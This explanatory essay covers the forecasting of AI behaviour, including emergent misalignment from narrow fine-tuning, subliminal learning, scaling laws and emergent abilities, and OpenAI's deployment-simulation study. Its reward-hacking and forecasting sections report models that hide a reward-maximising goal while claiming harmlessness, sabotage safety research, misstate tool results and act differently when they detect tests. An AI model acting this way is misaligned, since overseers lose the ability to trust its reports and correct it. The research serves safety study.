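*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey (one whose plan is recorded before any answers are collected) failed to predict the result. This is probably the survey that Evans and his colleagues ran before they announced their findings. According to his description, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), researchers read a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

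Asking people beforehand matters because the result can look obvious afterwards. The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* describes people on Twitter who said they would have expected the result, and expresses doubt that most of them would have. A referee for *Nature* also thought it unsurprising. Earlier work had found a single internal feature that controls whether a model refuses a request, and the referee suggested that narrow training might switch that feature off everywhere. The researchers replied that the misaligned answers came in response to harmless questions, where there was nothing to refuse, and their comparison with jailbroken models supports this reply.

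Evans himself called it "a little survey", so it is modest evidence. These experts did not foresee the result with what they knew at the time, but it may still have been foreseeable. Researchers have since found signs of it in models not yet fine-tuned.

### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained to write bad code may also change its answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about dinner guests. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn a harmful task narrowly, but that ordinary fine-tuning tends to change its behaviour more broadly.

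Researchers fine-tuned models on different harmful data and compared their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. The activations of all the models shifted in a similar way, and researchers call this shift a misalignment direction. Adding it to a model's activations makes misaligned answers more likely, and removing it makes them less likely.

To get the narrow version, they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

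$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmless reply with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning changes both to 0.5. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the probabilities had stayed the same. Developers can use this divergence as a penalty to discourage a model from changing replies they want left alone.

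Soligo and colleagues then compared the two versions. The broad one had a lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It also held up better under small changes and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in initial training. Training is therefore likely to arrive at the broad version unless something prevents it, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning does. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans suggested that the training encourages malice in one area without also encouraging the model to stay aligned elsewhere.

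Evans gave 80,000 Hours a more intuitive version of the argument. A language model has learned what sorts of characters exist from a vast amount of text, in which generally malicious characters are common. A character who is kind and honest about everything except Python code is very strange, so it is less likely to fit the examples. But Evans accepts that this is not a full explanation, because networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviour.

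The loss measurements help to explain why training on a particular set of harmful examples ends with the broad version. They don't explain where the broad version's advantage comes from, and they don't give developers a simple rule for predicting what else a model will learn from a new set of examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this account. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were indeed alike, with an average similarity of 0.77 in one model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its answers became more misaligned. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content roughly halved the effect on average.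 It therefore looks doubtful that all misalignment shares a single direction, though datasets in a similar format may share one.

They also argue that the effect is predictable. They ran the models on 822 questions before fine-tuning and measured how close the activations were to those for the harmful training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always got more harmful answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

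The correlation is impressive, but it is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using whichever layer gave the best result. Individual answers are presumably harder to predict. The method also ranks questions for a given model and dataset, which is different from predicting whether a new dataset will cause misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing kinds of explanation, based on a hidden malicious persona, the intention that the data imply and the training process itself, and concludes that the question is still open.

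### Harmless examples with unexpected effects

Harmless training examples can also have this kind of effect. Evans told 80,000 Hours that his group had trained a model to answer questions about birds using names that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century, giving the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about men and women. His group discovered this by accident, and it does not happen with every model. A developer who only wanted old-fashioned vocabulary would have had little reason to expect it.

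In a more contrived experiment, the group trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact mentioned Hitler or was enough to identify him. The model still said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had kept out of the data. A reviewer checking the examples one at a time could have approved them all.

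It can also be hard to predict where a learned behaviour will appear. In another experiment, the group trained a model on a large set of normal recipes mixed with a few poisonous ones, all of which contained fish or seafood. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A safety test that never mentioned the sea would probably have missed the problem.

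### Reward hacking

Unwanted behaviour sometimes comes from how the designers measure success. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers wanted. This is a particular risk in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and receives a score instead of a correct answer to copy.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and she scores each attempt by running it on three test lists. A program that sorts will get full marks, but so will one that can't sort and just contains the three expected answers. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write whichever kind it tried. The program with the stored answers may well be easier to come up with. She could prevent this by using new lists every time, but only if she had anticipated the problem.

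Anthropic has shown that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also develop bad behaviour that has nothing to do with coding. As Evans described the experiment to 80,000 Hours, the company put a Claude model through its standard training on coding tasks but included some on which the model could get a high score by cheating. The model learned to cheat. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, then replied that it aimed to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers used it to help with safety research on real code, it tried to sabotage the work.

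The experiment shows that flawed scoring can have the same sort of broad effect as bad examples, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. The evidence is also mixed. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on reward hacking in real coding tasks. The models showed more deception and sabotage of human oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

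### Predicting side effects from the data

Developers may not be able to predict such effects by reading the fine-tuning data beforehand. Evans described an experiment in which his group gave one model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, although the group had filtered out any numbers with a possible link to owls. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. It was strong only when both models came from the same original model, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any reader could decode.

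Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such effects without training the model. They run the original model on the proposed training examples and record its activations at the last token of each one. They average these into a single list of numbers, h, for each layer. Then they ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of h to its activations a while it answers:

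$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$$

The multiplier α sets the strength of the push. If the model then names pandas more often, the prediction is that training on those examples would have a similar effect. The method does not change the weights, and it takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

In one test, the method predicted that the language model Qwen2.5-32B would name pandas in 23.2% of its answers after fine-tuning. The actual figure was 63.4%, so the method correctly predicted a rise but badly underestimated its size. A keyword search and a check of the data's meaning by another language model both predicted 0%. The researchers had already used keyword and meaning checks to remove any example with a visible link to pandas, which makes the method's advantage in this comparison less striking.

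The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, varied even more. The table shows how often it named each favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, it predicted a modest rise, but the model came to name him almost every time. For New York City, it got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the model nearly stop naming New York, and the method did not predict that either.

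Even the good predictions may make the method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet trained her model may not know which value is best. Their test on insecure code was also inconclusive. They predicted that 44.9% of the model's replies to a set of attack prompts would be unsafe, and after training on insecure code the figure was 45.4%. But training on secure code raised it to 47.9%, so this test showed no effect specific to insecure code that the method could have predicted.

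The method also checks only for behaviour that someone has thought to ask about. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the insecure-code model sometimes listed leading Nazis. A developer fine-tuning a model on code would have had little reason to ask that question.

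## How much of a model's behaviour can be forecast before release?

Developers can forecast a new model's average error quite accurately from smaller models. They find it much harder to predict when a particular ability will appear. Researchers have only recently begun to check forecasts of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The most dependable forecasts are of loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, its loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe how the average loss falls as developers increase the size of a model, its training data and the computing power they spend on it. Researchers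 call this relationship a scaling law. It has the form of a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Taking logarithms gives ln L = ln a − b ln C, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Developers can extend the line to estimate the loss of a model they have not yet built. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 4 would fall to about 3.56, and another tenfold increase would reduce it to about 3.18.

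The loss of real models follows such lines closely over several orders of magnitude, as long as model size, data and computing power grow together. This makes a very large training run a less risky investment, because the company knows roughly what loss to expect.

A developer does not know what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a model from the British company DeepMind, showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, where guessing would score 25%, but the full 280-billion-weight model scored 60%.

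A model's loss can fall smoothly while an ability such as addition appears suddenly. Addition makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so even a big improvement in it hardly changes the average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on one day.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that extrapolating from the smaller models was not enough to predict such an ability. Their appendix lists 137 examples, according to the review *Emergence* (2025).

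### The choice of measure

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has four digits, as in 734 + 589 = 1,323, and the model has the same chance p of getting each digit right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole sum right is then p⁴. The table shows what p would have to be to produce GPT-3's scores:

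| Size of GPT-3 | Sums right | Digits right, if p⁴ holds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion weights | Under 1% | Under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The last column is only an illustration, but it rises much more evenly than the middle one. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition by how close the digits were to correct, the scores improved gradually. "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

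This explains the addition figures well. The jump still matters, because an accountant can't use a total with only three of its four digits correct. But the explanation offers a way to forecast the jump, by tracking the accuracy of individual digits in small models and working out when whole sums will start to come out right. This requires someone to know beforehand which ability to track and which gradual measure lies behind it.

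A gradual measure can improve even when a model gets no better at picking the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises using the Brier score for multiple-choice questions. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, because it scores 0 when A is right and 2 the other three-quarters of the time. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smooth curve on such a measure may partly reflect a model becoming less overconfident, even if its ability to pick the right option still appears suddenly.

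Work since 2025 has not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the jumps do not disappear under other measures and reports that breaks remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training. Baherwani and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. It stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. These last two results each track a single model during training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so both sides could be right.

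### One training run is not enough

Chance in training can also produce a jump. Researchers normally train only one model of each size and then draw a line through the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports on hundreds of small networks trained with different random seeds. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually. Anyone who had trained only one network of each size might have seen a sudden leap if one network happened to fall in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group. On a similar counting task, one seed produced a leap and another produced a nearly straight line.

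The two groups remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the original scoring did not cause the split.

The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They reset parts of the smallest version, which has half a billion weights, in 80 random ways and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above what guessing would achieve. A version three times as large reached that level at only 10%.

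A sensible forecast for an ability near this borderline is therefore a probability, such as a 60% chance that the next model will have it. A developer who can afford only one large run can't check that forecast well, since the model will either have the ability or lack it.

Other researchers try to detect an ability before ordinary tests can. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts will probably record no successes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure such low success rates and extrapolate them to larger models. It also describes work in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task to predict when larger models will be able to do it without fine-tuning.

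Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, goes further and claims to predict when an ability will appear in a particular training run, from internal patterns that form earlier. Howe carefully tested for false alarms on 33 models altered so that they could never acquire the ability. But the paper is a single-author preprint that covers only small models, and the method works only for abilities whose internal precursor is already known. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

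All these methods can forecast an ability only if someone has named it first. Ganguli and colleagues give an example of an ability that nobody had thought to name. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs could get it to talk about anything.

### Replaying old conversations

Before a release, developers usually test a model on difficult prompts, often ones that have caused trouble before. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a bad answer, but not how often ordinary users will get one. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast that rate directly. The method has five steps:

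1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A language model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour, and its share of the replies becomes the forecast.
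5. After the release, the same grader counts the same things in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations, covering four models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Eleven kinds involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's result.

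The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the 20 categories. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of such changes.

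Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the older tests' six misses have the same cause. Those tests found no extremist content from any of the models, so they could not predict whether it would rise or fall. With smaller changes included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Still, the extremism misses show a weakness of hand-picked prompts, which may not include whatever triggers the behaviour.

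The forecasts of actual rates were more uneven. The table shows five of those for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
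| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate for tool results had tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. Across three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because even a crude forecast would reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently far more common than others.

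### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. If asked for 17% of 2,340, for instance, it might do the sum in the browser and present the answer as something it had looked up. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

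The researchers traced most of their largest errors to the replay software, which did not reproduce the conditions of the real service. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the kind of conversation had changed, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the software. They estimate that without that difference, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed what they think was the main fault, but they do not report new forecasts to confirm the fix.

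The method also failed to beat the assumption that nothing would change, which takes no effort at all. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance. They scored each forecast with

$$S = -\left[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

where p is the forecast rate, q is the real one, and a lower score is better. For calculator hacking, q was 0.000352. The simulation's forecast of 0.000017 gives a score of about 0.0039, while GPT-5.2's old rate of 0.00011 gives about 0.0033. Common misbehaviours carry more weight in this score, so bad forecasts for calculator hacking and known falsehoods cancelled out successes elsewhere. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average.

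The forecasts were more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Accuracy here means how many times too high or too low a forecast was. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The main forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not complete until after its release. Williams and colleagues registered one set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, and a revised set on 20 April, after they had made the replays more realistic. They first looked at the real rates on 21 April, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the older tests (p = 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an advantage about 13% of the time). The final figure was p = 0.047, but it includes corrections the researchers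 made after seeing the results, and they say it does not count as confirmation.

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using private conversations and one of its own models as the grader. Registering the hypotheses and publishing the failures makes the study more believable, but outsiders cannot repeat it. They can run a similar study with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

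Simulated conversations can't reliably reveal rare disasters before release. If a model did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including a case. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will do with a new feature.

The replays have a clear advantage over ordinary tests because they don't look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests, about 5% of real conversations, and a similar share of replayed ones.

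Agents are harder to replay, because what they do next depends on the files and websites they find. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the damage the forecast is supposed to prevent. For coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself also gave realistic rates of misbehaviour, though that is easier than forecasting what a new model will do.

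### Asking the model

It would be much easier to ask a model how it will behave. Human experts failed to foresee emergent misalignment, but a model might be better at predicting its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine sets of behavioural tests, including tests of cheating, lying under pressure and demographic bias.

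One set of tests measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many academic subjects. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for itself in every subject. The real rate varied by subject, so the prediction did not show where the model was most likely to give in.

Blandfort and Pawar scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They averaged the results over models and tests:

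| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
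| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking models about "you" predicted their behaviour no better than asking about AI agents in general, though it should have if models had some private knowledge of themselves. Other models' predictions about themselves even fitted a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably picked up from text about such assistants.

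Asking about "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's prediction that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

Larger and newer models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the data don't rule out a small improvement. The researchers also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

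The most useful forecast in the table came from measuring other models, without querying the new one. A developer can do that today, but it only captures what models have in common. The average across models works very well for exam subjects because almost all models have difficulty with the same ones. It was no help in one of two tests of how agents handle company policies, where the correlation was −0.09.

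### From one setting to another

A developer can also test a model in one setting and hope it will behave similarly in others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that capable models are quite consistent across different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to guess. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

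From some of the answers, they estimated a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient is ill. They then used z to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where P is the probability of a yes, and α and β are constants fitted for each question. With β = 4 and α = 5.55, for example, the model would order the test 4% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2 and 90% of the time when z is 0.3. It would be acting roughly as if it had a rule to test anyone with more than a 20% chance of illness.

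For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate even when the researchers fitted the formula on two of the areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent decision worded differently.

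These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, because the questions were different. A model's estimate of how likely a patient is to be ill is a good predictor of whether it will order a test for that patient, but its estimate of how often it gives in to users is a poor predictor of how often it does. Smolin and Wilder also studied only single decisions about a yes-or-no fact, and they had to question the model about each case before they could predict anything. A model's estimate could also change as it reasoned. In two models they examined, about half the variation in the probabilities given for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write.

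*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that is cautious in one task is also cautious in others. Six models steered a drone in uncertain wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, the model rated the danger before choosing an action, so the researchers could tell whether a model that took a risk had overlooked it or had recognised and accepted it.

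Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, which was the most cautious of the six with patients and with money but the most reckless with the drone. The researchers report perfect agreement between the tasks, but only after leaving Grok 4 out. With all six included, the order in the drone task had a rank correlation of just 0.33 with the order in each of the others, which could easily be chance in so small a group. How sharply a model reacted to rising danger did not carry over reliably between tasks either.

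## Why might unpredictability be worth having?

Better forecasts are an improvement only if people want fewer surprises, and some writers argue that certain surprises are worth having. Some mean results that nobody foresaw, some mean variation between attempts, and others mean machines that do not fully conform to the rules of their time. A good argument for one of these may not support the others.

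### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of machines in general, a program's output can contain only what its programmer put there.

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection in a paper on whether machines can think. He took the best version of the objection to be that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replied that machines surprised him very often. He mostly blamed himself for calculating too little beforehand or too carelessly, perhaps by assuming that the voltage was the same in two places when it wasn't. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone who knows the rules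 of arithmetic can still learn something by working out a long multiplication.

Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Turing could presumably have worked out any result himself, since he had written the program, but it was unpredictable to people who saw only the inputs and outputs.

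A machine can surprise people, but surprise is weak evidence that the machine has originated anything. People are also surprised when they guess a voltage wrong. Turing expected his critics to say that the creative act took place in the mind of the surprised person, and he answered that this is equally true when the surprise comes from another person or a book. That is a fair defence of machines, but it doesn't show that surprise measures originality.

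A new result must be unforeseen, because anyone who had foreseen it in full would already have it. But it need not be random or unreliable. If a computer multiplies two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the product is new, yet it is neither random nor doubtful. A sequence of 100 coin tosses is almost certainly new too, since there are about 10^30 possibilities, but it is useless. So making a model harder to predict does not necessarily make it more inventive.

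### Turing's random element

Turing proposed that instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind, researchers should write a simpler one, like a child's mind, and teach it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and recommended some randomness because he thought it helps in such a search.

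Turing's example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. The only answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Counting up works much better here, because it reaches 81 on the 31st try, while picking at random from the 149 numbers, without keeping track of earlier picks, takes 149 tries on average.

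Turing's general point holds when there are many solutions but they are bunched together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, all at the end of the list. A search from the beginning takes 901 tries to find one, while random picking takes ten on average. A search from the other end would succeed at once, so picking randomly protects against an unlucky starting point. Turing expected learning to be like this, with a very large number of satisfactory solutions.

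Turing didn't want the machine's behaviour to be random. He thought intelligent behaviour was probably a departure from the complete discipline of ordinary computation, but "a rather slight one". He also noted that an experimenter need not rely on random changes, because if she can trace the cause of a weakness, she can probably think of a change that will fix it.

### Can machine learning produce new science?

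Philosophers of science have a modern version of Lovelace's objection. People choose a network's training data, label it with concepts they already have and interpret the results with theories they already hold, so it is hard to see how the network could change those concepts or theories. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion replies to Ratti and Boge, two philosophers who argue along these lines.

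Ratti, who writes about molecular biology and genomics, distinguishes three grades of novelty. The weakest adds a model to an existing family. A stronger grade changes a model, for instance by revising a biological mechanism. The strongest changes the concepts biologists use to describe what they study. Ratti believes machine learning achieves only the weakest in practice, because biologists use existing theory to judge whether an unexpected output is reliable. Boge accepts that neural networks might prompt a radical change in concepts, but he thinks this is unlikely where there is little theory to help interpret the output, unless people with the right unusual ideas happen to be present.

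Champion answers that people can label a phenomenon without understanding it. In one of her examples, researchers trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. They could label the places where aftershocks had occurred, but they didn't know what determined the pattern. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the network scored 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theory. Researchers then studied the map of its predictions and found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in them and pointed to a better theory.

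Champion also argues that machine learning can have a large effect on science without changing its concepts. It can produce a surprising result, meaning one that changes how useful scientists expect an idea to be. Physicists used a search program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program could use two crystals, each of which was thought to produce three-dimensional entanglement, so the physicists expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a design with ten. When the physicists investigated, they discovered that the design also used an event in which both crystals fire together. The program was not a neural network, and the physicists could explain the result once they had seen it.

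A result can also reduce what Champion calls blindness, which is uncertainty about how useful an idea is. Suppose a scientist rates an idea's likely value at 5 out of 10 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 10. An experiment that moves the estimate to 9 is a surprise, while one that leaves it at 5 but narrows the range to between 4 and 6 reduces blindness. Champion puts the aftershock network in the second group, because researchers had been very unsure whether theory could be much improved, and the network's accuracy showed that it could.

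Third, a result may draw attention to something true that nobody had thought to consider. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two economists, trained a model on arrest records and mug shots from a county in North Carolina to predict which defendants judges would detain before trial. They then generated pairs of faces that were as alike as possible but had very different predicted chances of detention, and asked non-experts to describe the difference. The model predicted release more often for defendants who looked well-groomed or "heavy-faced". Previous research had not identified either feature, and known features such as attractiveness did not account for most of the model's predictive power. The economists still planned to study whether these features influence judges or are only correlated with something that does.

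These cases only partly support the idea that unpredictability is useful. The photon design was valuable partly because it contradicted experts' expectations, but the aftershock network was valuable because it made aftershocks easier to predict. Champion argues that a large reduction in blindness is mostly incompatible with surprise, since people who are very unsure about an idea have no firm belief for the result to overturn. A discovery can therefore be important without being very surprising.

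Champion comes closest to recommending less control when discussing learning without "local theory", meaning theory that defines or explains the thing being studied. Astronomers who wanted a new way to classify galaxies gave a program 49 measured attributes and let it sort the galaxies into ten groups. They didn't tell it where one type should end and another begin, so they couldn't foresee the groups. They gave up control of the categories, but still chose the measurements and the method, and could judge the groups afterwards.

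### Many attempts and a good checker

Champion cites a theory of creativity by the psychologist Donald Campbell to explain how useful surprises arise. In this theory, people come up with ideas without knowing which will work, then test them and keep the good ones. If the theory is right, widely different ideas help, because the bad ones can be thrown away. How much they help depends on how many attempts are made and on whoever or whatever chooses between them.

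Suppose a bakery asks a language model for slogans, and their quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely their quality varies around the average. If the baker takes the first slogan, she can expect average quality. If she asks for ten and keeps the best, it will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a hundred slogans, the figure rises to about 2.51.

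This assumes that she can tell which slogan is really the best. A checker, which may be a person, a test or another program, usually sees quality imperfectly. If r is the correlation between the checker's scores and true quality, the average gain from choosing the top-scoring attempt is

$$G = r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where m_n is the average height of the best of n attempts, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten). When r is 0.5, a slogan that scores two standard deviations above average is on average only one standard deviation better than usual, so the gain is half as large. The table gives the gain when σ is 1:

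| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker with r = 0.5 | Choice at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
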